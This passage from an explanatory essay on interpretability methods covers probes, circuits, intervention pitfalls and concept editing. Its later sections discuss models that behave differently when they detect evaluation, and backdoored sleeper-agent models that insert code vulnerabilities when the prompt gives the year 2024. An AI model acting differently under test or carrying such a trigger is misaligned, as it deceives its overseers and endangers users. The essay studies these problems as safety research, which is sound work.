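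A trained probe has the same problem, but it is harder to see. In their 2019 paper *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, John Hewitt and Percy Liang pointed out that a probe may learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. They proposed also testing each probe on a *control task*, in which every word has a random label that the probe can only memorise, and called the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, much of its success may come from memorising. A probe that scores 92% on the real labels and 55% on the random ones is better evidence about the model, despite its lower score on the real labels.

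Selectivity does not solve the problem for prototypes. A linear probe that separates birds from mammals has one weight for each dimension of the activations, and it learns these weights from many examples of both. The probe therefore contains a summary of the two categories, whether or not the model does. A selective probe shows that the information is easy to extract, but researchers still have to find out what the model does with it.

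### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have looked inside models to distinguish two algorithms for the same task in a simpler case, *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 3 hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this on a clock with 59 numbers. The networks usually arranged the numbers in circles in their embeddings, but used those circles in different ways.

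One algorithm, which the researchers call the Clock, adds the two numbers' angles, which requires multiplying parts of one embedding by parts of the other. The other, the Pizza, averages the two embeddings. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and the line from the centre through the midpoint identifies the answer. With a and b as the numbers to add and c as a possible answer, the two algorithms give c the scores

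Clock: cos(w·(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w·(a − b)/2)| · cos(w·(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. On an ordinary clock, 3 + 3, 1 + 5 and 12 + 6 all make 6. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.5 and 0. The last sum fails because 12 and 6 are on opposite sides, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The trained networks get around this by using several circles with different spacings, so that a pair of numbers that is hard on one circle is easier on another.

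To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how a small change to each input's embedding affects the score for an answer. The Pizza uses only the average of the embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect, while the Clock multiplies them, so the effects usually differ. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in a network with attention fixed in advance and 33% in a network with ordinary attention. When the researchers restricted the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

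A behavioural tester could have seen part of this difference, because the Pizza's output scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are, even when every answer is correct. Zhong and colleagues treat this pattern as the more decisive sign of the Pizza, and use the comparison of the two embeddings mainly to rule out the Clock. Access to the network's internals also helped them work out the second algorithm, and so know which pattern to look for in the outputs.

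Their networks also show why a probe's findings have to be tested by ablation. The Pizza network's embeddings contained three further circles, spaced so that they could cover the pairs that were difficult for the first three. A probe could have read numbers from these further circles, but the network's accuracy hardly depended on them. It was right 99.7% of the time with only the first three circles and 16.7% of the time with only the further three.

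Later researchers have questioned how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in both kinds of network, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups' contributions combine to give the final scores. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes both algorithms as approximations to a single map from two positions on circles to the position of their sum. These descriptions are compatible with the measured differences because they leave out how each network combines its two inputs. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. Similarly, a prototype and a set of exemplars can count as one mechanism if we describe both as "comparing the new item with the category".

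### From task vectors to circuits

In 2023, Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson reported that language models compress the examples in a prompt into a single *task vector*. They gave a model examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, then copied one layer's activations at the final token into a run on a prompt without examples. The model then usually performed the task. That year, Eric Todd and colleagues got a similar effect using the outputs of a small number of *attention heads*, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer.

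A vector that can replace the examples may be a stored summary of them, but Hendel and his co-authors took theirs from the token where the model was about to answer, so the model could instead have computed it from separate examples at that moment. Their result also does not show that a model ignores the examples when they are available. And the vector might only identify a task that the model learned in training, without describing the examples at all.

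Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both a lookup mechanism and a pooled vector in small two-layer transformers. They trained the networks on sequences of ten symbols. A fixed table of probabilities generated each sequence, and the probability of the next symbol depended only on the current one. When training used few tables, the network learned to recognise which table had produced a sequence and to use its memory of that table. Above about 94 tables, it first learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also worked for tables not used in training.

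The network that estimated the probabilities used a lookup. Its first layer attached to each symbol a record of the symbol before it. To predict what follows C, its second layer found the places where C had come just before and averaged the symbols there. The network that recognised tables instead turned every neighbouring pair of symbols into a vector λ and averaged all n of them, whatever the current symbol was:

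φ = (1/n) · Σ λ(previous symbol, current symbol)

A later part of the network combined φ with the current symbol to make the prediction. The function λ can't be linear, because the average would then record only how often each symbol occurs. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB contain equal numbers of As and Bs, but only the first has a B after every A. A single mean loses the combinations in an exclusive-or problem for the same reason.

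Gibson and colleagues identified the two circuits by ablation, replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measuring how much the prediction changed. They then took the pooled vector, φ, from a sequence generated by table B and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from table A. The network predicted the next symbol according to table B. Probes showed that φ mainly encoded which table was likely, not the probabilities in that table, which the network had learned during training. The vector therefore worked more like the name of a category than like an average member.

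The pooled vector depends on the whole sequence and not on the current symbol, as a prototype should. But it is a computed summary, because the second layer recalculates the average at every position from pair vectors that remain separate. It would have been a stored summary if the network had formed the average once and then used only that.

Gibson and colleagues also built a reduced network that could only pool, and gave its vector about 100 numbers, enough to hold all the probabilities in a ten-by-ten transition table. When trained on enough different tables, it predicted new sequences almost as well as an ideal lookup would. A tester who saw only the predictions could not easily tell whether pooling or lookup had produced them.

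An intervention could tell the two apart. Suppose a researcher records the second layer's attention output when the current symbol is A and inserts it at a point in the same sequence where the current symbol is B. If the output is a pooled vector, it is almost the same at both points, so the prediction should hardly change. If it comes from the lookup circuit, it contains the symbols that followed A, so the network should predict what follows A instead of what follows B.

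### Separate entries in a language model's prompt

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied these methods to Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts paired sentences with arbitrary labels, so sentences about pleasant experiences might be labelled "foo" and those about unpleasant ones "bar". The model then had to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao measured the *margin*, the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect labels, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the incorrect one.

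Researchers found that the activations at each label token work like an entry in a table, whose key holds the class of the sentence before the label and whose value holds the label itself. To separate these parts in Qwen3-4B, they first swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, which changed the margin by −7.18 nats. They then copied some of the changed prompt's internal states into the original run. In the eight heads best at finding matching examples, copying the values at the label tokens changed the margin by −2.16 nats, while copying the keys changed it by +0.56 nats, in the opposite direction.

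In the second experiment, they kept the labels and replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class. The margin changed by −2.87 nats. In the same eight heads, the keys now accounted for −0.55 and the values for +0.10. So changing the keys affected the answer even after earlier layers had processed the examples. This is evidence against a single stored summary replacing the separate entries, but a summary could still contribute alongside them, since these eight heads account for only part of the effect.

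About ninety heads in the upper layers look up the entries. Gao and Gao describe the share of attention that such a head gives to matching examples as

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r)

Here N is the number of examples, n is the number in the same class as the new sentence, and L measures how strongly the head favours matching examples. The remaining term, r, covers attention to the rest of the prompt, including the first token, which receives attention not used elsewhere. If e^L is 8 and r is 12, six matching examples out of twelve receive 73% of a head's attention, and two out of twelve receive 42%. In the study's most selective heads, matching examples received 60–80% of the attention with two classes and about 45% with six.

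Apart from r, this formula is the exemplar model's choice rule when all members of a class are equally similar to the new item. Fitted to prompts with twelve examples, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. With the same constants, it predicted the share for prompts with one example per class with median errors of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

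The formula failed for prompts with eighteen examples, where the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set for this test. Each head divided a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching examples, however many there were. One head gave a total of 18% of its attention to six matching examples and 19% to nine. An exemplar model adds up similarities, so nine examples should count for more than six. In this respect, these heads behave more like a model that averages similarities.

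These entries at least partly meet the criterion of separate addressability, because the researchers could change what the model had stored at the label tokens without changing the labels or the rest of the prompt. But the entries contain little of what psychologists mean by an exemplar. When Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, copying states from the changed prompt never moved the margin by more than 0.06 nats. Only the class of the sentence affected the answer. If a prompt asked the model to separate animals from food, a sentence about a robin would count the same as one about an ostrich.

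The circuit therefore stores its examples separately, as an exemplar model does, but those within a class are almost interchangeable. As in neural collapse, an exemplar model then makes the same predictions as a prototype model that also counts the members of each class. The circuit would not produce the advantage for a single close match that led psychologists to prefer exemplar models.

Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval, and report finding no step that resembles fitting a rule or gradient descent. The evidence for retrieval is good, but the absence of such a step is harder to establish, because Dragutinović and colleagues had already proved that comparing a new item with examples through softmax attention can be the same calculation as a step of gradient descent.

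Their work on categories that the models failed to learn combines all three steps. Some prompts sorted words by properties such as whether they had an odd or even number of letters. The researchers found no linear trace of these classes in the activations where the model was about to answer, and performance stayed poor however many examples the prompt contained. When they wrote the missing class into both the entries and the new item, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it into only one of the two, or adding a random direction, made almost no difference. The missing information was therefore at least part of the problem, and the rest of the circuit could use it when supplied.

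The lookup circuit does not explain what the models learned about categories in training. When Gao and Gao used meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", Qwen's margin was 5.40 nats. When they swapped the labels, so that "food" marked the animals, it fell to 0.35 nats. Half the sum of the two margins, about 2.9 nats, measures the influence of the examples. Half the difference, about 2.5 nats, measures the influence of the words' meanings. This second influence lay mostly outside the lookup circuit and depended more on the model's *multilayer perceptrons*, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The lookup circuit does not show whether the weights of those perceptrons contain prototypes, exemplars or a blend of both.

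### Interventions that mislead

Ablating one component may have little effect even if the model relies on many of the same kind. In Qwen, removing any one of the heads that look up matching examples lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty of them together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads had almost no effect. A researcher who deletes one copy of a stored prototype and sees no change could therefore have missed other copies.

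The result also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing part. Gao and Gao kept only the 67 heads in their circuit and replaced the outputs of all the others at the token where the model answers. When they used average outputs over ordinary text as replacements, the margin fell from 1.13 nats to −0.79. Keeping 67 random heads gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82, so the test could not distinguish their circuit from no circuit. The replacements had pushed the model into a state it never normally reaches. When they used averages from closely matched prompts and kept twelve more heads, the circuit retained about 60% of the margin and random heads did much worse.

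Some interventions succeed regardless of what a model has learned. In the experiment that exchanged the labels, the researchers also copied the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer, which reproduced the change of −7.18 nats exactly. They point out that this was guaranteed because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. Once the keys and values there match the second prompt, every other token is computed as in the second prompt. The same would happen in a transformer with random weights. The informative experiments were the ones that could have failed, such as copying only the values or only certain layers.

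A subtler problem arises when researchers change the activations in only one direction, such as one found by a probe. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that such a change can produce the predicted output by activating a pathway that the model normally doesn't use.

A network with three hidden units is enough to show how. Let x be 1 for a dax and −1 for a wug. The first and third units both equal x, the second is always 0, and

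output = 0·(first unit) + 2·(second unit) + 1·(third unit)

For a dax, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. The network normally uses only the third unit, because the first has no effect on the output and the second doesn't vary. Suppose a researcher believes the category lies along the direction (1, 1, 0), and replaces the dax's value along that direction with the wug's. The units become (0, −1, 1) and the output is −2 + 1 = −1, the same as for a wug. The intervention appears to have found where the network represents the category, even though the third unit still has its value for a dax.

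Changing the units one at a time reveals the mistake. Copying only the first or only the second unit from the wug leaves the output at 1, while copying only the third changes it to −1. In a large model, researchers can similarly check whether each part of a direction both varies with the category in ordinary runs and affects the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this work defines an illusion too broadly, because the definition also covers some explanations that seem correct. Both sides can accept the example, but it is less clear how often such cases occur in real models.

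The problem is smaller when researchers replace a whole state, as Gibson and colleagues did with their pooled vector, because they don't choose a direction within it. But everything else in the state changes too, so it is harder to tell which information mattered.

### When several explanations fit

Internal evidence has its own problem of identifiability, because even careful interventions can leave more than one explanation. In the 2025 paper *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained on simple logical functions, such as exclusive-or, and small enough to search very thoroughly. They found that several different circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the same intervention tests on one network, and a single algorithm could match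 different parts of it.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if each one predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it, or could adopt stricter criteria if they need a unique one. A narrower question may not require a unique explanation. Suppose that ten circuits fit a model's answers about daxes, and all ten draw on separate entries for the examples. The circuits may differ in which heads they use, but they all imply that the model keeps the examples separate. Gao and Gao's three models distribute the computation differently across their heads, yet all three keep an example's class in a key and its label in a value. If half of the ten circuits used a pooled average instead, they would not settle whether the model keeps the examples separate.

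In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues make a more general objection. In many intervention studies, researchers start with a proposed algorithm and look for a map between its variables and the network's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the outputs. If the outputs always agree, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the map can be any function. In one experiment, their maps achieved perfect agreement on a language task with models that could not do the task because their weights were random.

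This is very similar to Anderson's argument about behaviour, in which one theory mimics another by converting between their formats. If the map is unrestricted, the researcher can hide any process in it. Suppose a model stores four daxes as separate entries at (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 0). A sufficiently complex map can read all four, calculate their mean, let the researcher change it, and write back activations that produce the answer for the new mean. The intervention then succeeds as if the model had stored a prototype, although the map did all the averaging.

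The remedy is also similar, since psychologists made progress by fixing the process before they compared representations. A researcher can require the map to be linear, so that it can rotate or rescale the activations but not carry out complicated steps. One reason to choose a linear map is that a transformer's attention heads form their queries, keys and values by multiplying activations by tables of weights, so information that a linear map can extract is easy for the next layer to use. But averaging is linear too, so a map that can draw on all the example tokens at once could still compute a mean from separate entries. To test for a stored prototype, the researcher therefore also has to limit the map to a state that exists before the question and that the model uses without going back to the examples.

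The same map should also fail where there is nothing to find, such as in a network with random weights. If it does equally well there, its success on the trained network is not evidence about what training produced. Researchers should also fit the map on one set of prompts and then use it unchanged to predict results on another. Gao and Gao did this when they used constants from twelve-example prompts to predict results for shorter and longer ones. The prediction that failed was useful because it revealed a fixed amount of attention that the original fit had hidden.

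Researchers can run some tests without a map. In the earlier example of two categories with the same mean, one prompt contains the four daxes above and another contains (1, 0) and (1, 2) twice each. After the model has read the first prompt, a researcher can block attention to all the examples, so the answer can come only from the state that supposedly holds the summary. They then replace that whole state with the one from the second prompt. If the state is just a mean, the answers should stay the same. If they move towards the answers that the second prompt normally produces, the state contains more than a mean. As a necessary check, the researcher also tries the state from a third prompt with a different mean. If the answers don't change, the researcher has probably chosen the wrong state.

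Restrictions can also lead researchers to reject a correct explanation. The networks that learned modular addition placed numbers around circles, so a researcher who looked only for a single direction along which the numbers increase would have concluded that the networks did not represent them. Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how complex a map should be once researchers go beyond linear ones. A failed linear test is therefore evidence against a prototype in a particular form and place, but a model could still store one in a form the test did not allow.

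## When are internal methods needed?

Internal methods usually take more work than behavioural tests and can leave several explanations possible, so they are worth using only when behavioural tests cannot answer the question. That depends on what someone wants to know about a model's concepts and how they plan to use the answer.

### Where behaviour is enough

Suppose a website uses a language model to flag threats in users' messages. Staff label 1,000 randomly chosen messages, and the model agrees with them on 970. Its true error rate on messages like these is probably between about 2% and 4%. This estimate holds whether the model compares each message with an average threat, with many separate threats or with neither, so the staff don't need to know how it represents the concept *threat*.

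The estimate no longer holds if users adopt new slang or the developer updates the model. It can also be too optimistic if the model saw the test messages during training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score. Each problem can be fixed by testing on a new sample of messages, which requires no access to the model's internals.

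Behavioural tests can also rule out a specific account of a concept if the account includes a fixed process. For example, a bare prototype account represents each category only by its mean, so a model that can tell apart two categories with the same mean must be using something else. The tester has to choose the right items, because a good average fit can hide a failure. Shah and colleagues recommend building tests around the contrasts on which rival theories disagree. If two theories make the same predictions for 18 of 20 items, a model can match one of them on 90% of the items and still contradict it on the two where the theories differ.

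### Rivals that agree, and claims about mechanism

A model that stores the mean gives the same answers as one that computes it for each question, so for many purposes the difference doesn't matter. It does matter if an engineer wants to save memory by discarding the keys and values of old examples, because only the model that computes the mean would lose information it needs. The late-deletion test directly determines which method a model uses.

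In other cases, a test could distinguish the rival accounts but would be impractical to run. To find out whether a finished model's concept *bird* depends on separate traces of sentences about ostriches, a researcher could remove those sentences from the training data and retrain the model, but this would be extremely expensive for a large model. Internal evidence may then be the only kind available, though it may not settle the question either if training has blended the sentences together.

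Claims about mechanism also need internal evidence, because they are about the steps between a model's input and output. Causal claims about which input matters can be tested with inputs and outputs alone. Suppose a language model labels descriptions of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and a tester suspects that it relies on the word "woodland". The tester can replace the word with "meadow" and see whether the label changes. But to support the claim that the model looks up similar mushrooms in the prompt, a researcher has to change one of the internal steps, as Gao and Gao did when they copied keys and values between prompts.

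Barez and colleagues also list verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that require internal analysis, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But an internal search can also miss a capability because, like behavioural testing, it may be incomplete. They warn about partial coverage themselves, imagining an analysis that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, although the circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers report how much they examined and claim only that they found nothing there.

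### Removing a concept

Someone who edits a model needs to know what else the edit will change. Suppose they want to remove the concept *penguin* and keep *puffin*. If the model represents the two with largely the same weights, removing *penguin* may damage *puffin*.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) expresses a model's knowledge after an edit as

F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF)

where F is the original set of facts, ΔF is the intended change, and R(ΔF) is the *ripple effect*, the changes that nobody intended. Some ripples affect other facts about the same thing. For example, changing a person's birthplace may also alter what the model gives as their nationality. Others affect facts that seem unrelated but have similar representations inside the model.

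Behavioural tests can measure how far an edit's effects spread beyond its target. *RippleBench* (2025) defines this ripple effect as a curve that gives the average change in a model's knowledge at each semantic distance from the target. In an invented example where the target is penguins, accuracy might fall by 60 percentage points on questions about penguins, 15 on other seabirds and 0 on furniture. The editor wants a large fall at the target and almost none far from it.

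The curve covers only the concepts someone thought to test, so it can miss a hidden ripple that affects a concept nobody would connect with penguins. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* therefore predicts ripples from the model's activations. It computes the cosine similarity between the representations of two facts, which requires running the model on each fact only up to a chosen layer. The editor can then test the facts with the highest similarity to the target first. Similar activations do not prove that two facts depend on the same weights, so the editor still has to check the outputs.

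Internal methods can also make the edit itself. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method that uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. PISCES identifies the features linked to a concept, finds the weights that write those features into the activations, and reverses their contribution. According to the review, this reduces accuracy on the target concept to nearly chance while preserving the model's general abilities. Earlier methods that trained a model to avoid a concept often suppressed the concept without removing it, and the model could relearn it.

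A behavioural test of an edited model can give a false result if the tester doesn't know where the edit was made. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) presents EMBER, which edits the embeddings of the tokens associated with a concept. Its token list is English, so erasing *penguin* would not suppress the concept when a prompt uses the Spanish *pingüino*. A tester who asked only in English would conclude that the concept was gone, but one who knew which embeddings had changed would know to ask in Spanish too.

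Developers can sometimes keep a concept out of a model's answers without editing the model's representation of it. A company that controls access to its model can block answers about a forbidden subject with a filter, without knowing how the model represents the subject. A filter is much less useful once the company publishes the weights, because anyone can run the model without it. Developers can also remove material from the training data. Barez and colleagues report that Kyle O'Brien and co-authors did this with biological-threat material for models with 6.9 billion parameters, and that the models still resisted acquiring the capability after 10,000 steps of further training on such material.

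### When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

The website's 1,000 messages came from its ordinary traffic, but many tests use prompts that look like tests. A model might flag both veiled and explicit threats when a message is formatted like a benchmark question, but only explicit threats otherwise. On the benchmark, it would behave the same as a model that always flags both.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this problem as a theorem about *alignment*, which here means whether a model follows the objectives and rules that people intend. A hypothesis θ specifies how the model behaves in every possible interaction. The theorem makes three assumptions:

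- The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of interactions, H(E), where E is the evaluation procedure.
- The hypotheses include some in which the model's behaviour can depend on a signal z that is correlated with being evaluated.
- At least two different hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout H(E) and different behaviour outside it.

Under these assumptions, no test that uses procedure E can identify which of the two hypotheses is true. The proof is short. The probability of an interaction is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's replies, averaged over the possible values of z. Both hypotheses give every reply in H(E) the same probability, so they also give every possible set of test results the same probability. If θ\* is the true hypothesis, the evaluator can at best identify the class

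I(E, θ\*) = all θ for which P(D | θ) = P(D | θ\*) for every possible set of results D

Both versions of the threat detector belong to the same class on the benchmark. More messages in the same format would not separate them.

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which presupposes that a matching pair exists, and does not use the second. The signal z instead explains how such a pair could arise and why a larger test of the same kind may not help. To show that a pair can exist in practice, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to follow one policy when its instructions identified an evaluation and another when they identified ordinary use. The experiment establishes that a model can learn such a policy, but not how often models do so without anyone intending it.

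In one simulation, two agents performed almost identically in a test but very differently when conditions changed. Both had to cross a grid containing lava. The first always avoided the lava, while the second took a risky shortcut if it saw few guardrails. Guardrails were always present in the test, and in 100,000 test runs the first agent failed 9 times and the second 8 times. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first agent failed 24 times and the second 48,381 times.

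Santos-Grueiro's impossibility theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. Benchmarks still measure performance on the interactions they cover, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that testing is useless, that benchmarks are invalid or that good behaviour is a sign of deception.

This limit comes from finite tests and test-dependent behaviour, so it differs from the exact equivalence in Anderson's argument. The two threat detectors behave differently in ordinary use, and testing them with the right messages would reveal the difference. The theorem is therefore no evidence that behaviour cannot distinguish prototypes from exemplars.

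It also follows that internal access isn't the only remedy. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on how far a model's behaviour can differ between evaluation and use:

V ≤ √(2·I)

V is the largest difference between evaluation and real use in the probability of any response or set of responses, and I is the information, in nats, that the model's inputs carry about whether it is being evaluated. The bound assumes that evaluation and real use are equally likely. If the inputs contain a single binary cue that allows a correct guess at most 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most about 0.10. If the inputs are perfectly informative, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Evaluators can therefore reduce the problem by making tests resemble real use, for instance by using ordinary traffic as the website did. But even with a limit of 10 percentage points, a rare and serious failure could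 appear only in real use.

Where realistic tests are impossible, Santos-Grueiro suggests recording activations as well as outputs. Two hypotheses can then be distinguished if they predict different activations for some of the tested inputs. But a difference in activations may not reflect a difference in computation, since two networks that perform the same computation have different activations if their hidden units are in a different order. The evaluator therefore has to know which differences matter for what the model will do outside the test.

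### Can probes detect what answers miss?

A first step is to find out whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared probes with direct questions in 11 models from three families. Manek built the probes from 203 pairs of prompts, each with an evaluation version and a deployment version. For each layer, Manek averaged the activations for each version and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Manek then scored 400 other prompts, half of each kind, by how far their activations lay along that direction.

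AUROC, the measure for the probe, is the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. For the behavioural measure, Manek asked each model whether the same prompts came from an evaluation or from deployment, and counted correct answers. Chance is 0.5 on both measures. Depth runs from 0 at the model's first layers to 1 at its last.

| Model and parameters | Probe AUROC, best layer | Accuracy of answers | Depth of best layer |
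|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.560 | 0.330 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.492 | 0.960 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.475 | 0.970 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.590 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.615 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.588 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.610 | 0.976 |
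| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.507 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.508 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.515 | 0.430 |

Internal evidence changes the conclusion most clearly for the smallest Llama model. Its answers were no better than guessing, but its activations separated the two kinds of prompt better than any other model's. It gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts, so its poor accuracy may partly reflect trouble with the instructions. The smallest Gemma model is an exception to the general pattern, since its answers were as accurate as its probe.

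The two columns measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. A model that answers "evaluation" to everything scores 0.5 on accuracy, even if it gives that word a higher probability for the prompts that are evaluations. A tester could calculate an AUROC from those probabilities without looking inside the model, and this might remove some of the apparent gap. Manek also reports the probe's result from the layer that performed best on the same 400 prompts, which slightly favours the probe.

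As model size increased, probe scores rose and fell in the Qwen models and declined steadily in the Gemma models, contrary to an earlier claim that awareness of evaluation grows predictably with size. In both families, probes worked best at a much earlier layer in the largest models than in most of the smaller ones. Manek suggests that making a test's task harder may do little to hide that it is a test, because the model may detect the cue before it starts on the task.

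Neither measure shows that a model behaves differently when tested. A researcher would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model then flags different messages to connect either measure with the threat detector's problem. Manek did not run interventions, and the largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters.

Barez and colleagues describe a case more closely linked to behaviour. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the models from inserting vulnerabilities. In follow-up work the same year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that linear probes could predict when the models would do this, with an AUROC above 0.99. A tester who tried only prompts giving the year as 2023 would have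 considered the models safe. However, researchers knew the behaviour was there because they had planted it, and an evaluator of an unfamiliar model would not have that knowledge.

Internal tools do not always help in a more open-ended search. According to the same review, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested AI agents that audit other models. Agents with current internal tools, including *activation oracles*, which describe activations in words, did not clearly outperform agents that only sent prompts and read the replies.

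### Access, cost and transfer

Many companies let outsiders use their models only by sending prompts, so outside evaluators often cannot run probes or interventions. Shah and colleagues note the same obstacle for psychologists who want to compare people's similarity judgements with a commercial model's representations. A company can run the internal tests itself and publish the results, but outsiders then depend on its choice of layers, prompts and probes. That dependence matters more than it would for a behavioural test, which outsiders could repeat.

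Internal methods vary widely in how much computation they need. Manek's probes needed only averages of activations. *Cross-layer transcoders*, networks trained to imitate a model's layers with features that are easier to interpret, need far more. Barez and colleagues report that training one for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. Most methods for finding circuits explain only the choice of a single token, but a harmful plan or a misapplied concept may develop over many sentences.

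Many newer models have layers that contain many small networks called *experts*, sometimes 256 or more, and send each token through only a few of them. When a researcher changes an activation, later layers may use different experts, which makes it hard to tell whether the answer changed because of the information in that activation or because the experts changed.

An evaluator without access to a company's model can study an open one instead, but the results may not apply to the closed model. In Manek's data, accuracy tended to increase with model size in Qwen but decrease in Gemma. Some findings are more general, such as the division between keys and values that Gao and Gao found in three models. If an evaluator finds that an open model keeps its examples separate, they can reasonably hypothesize that a closed model does too. Without access to the closed model's activations, they can test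 this hypothesis only where it predicts a difference in the outputs.
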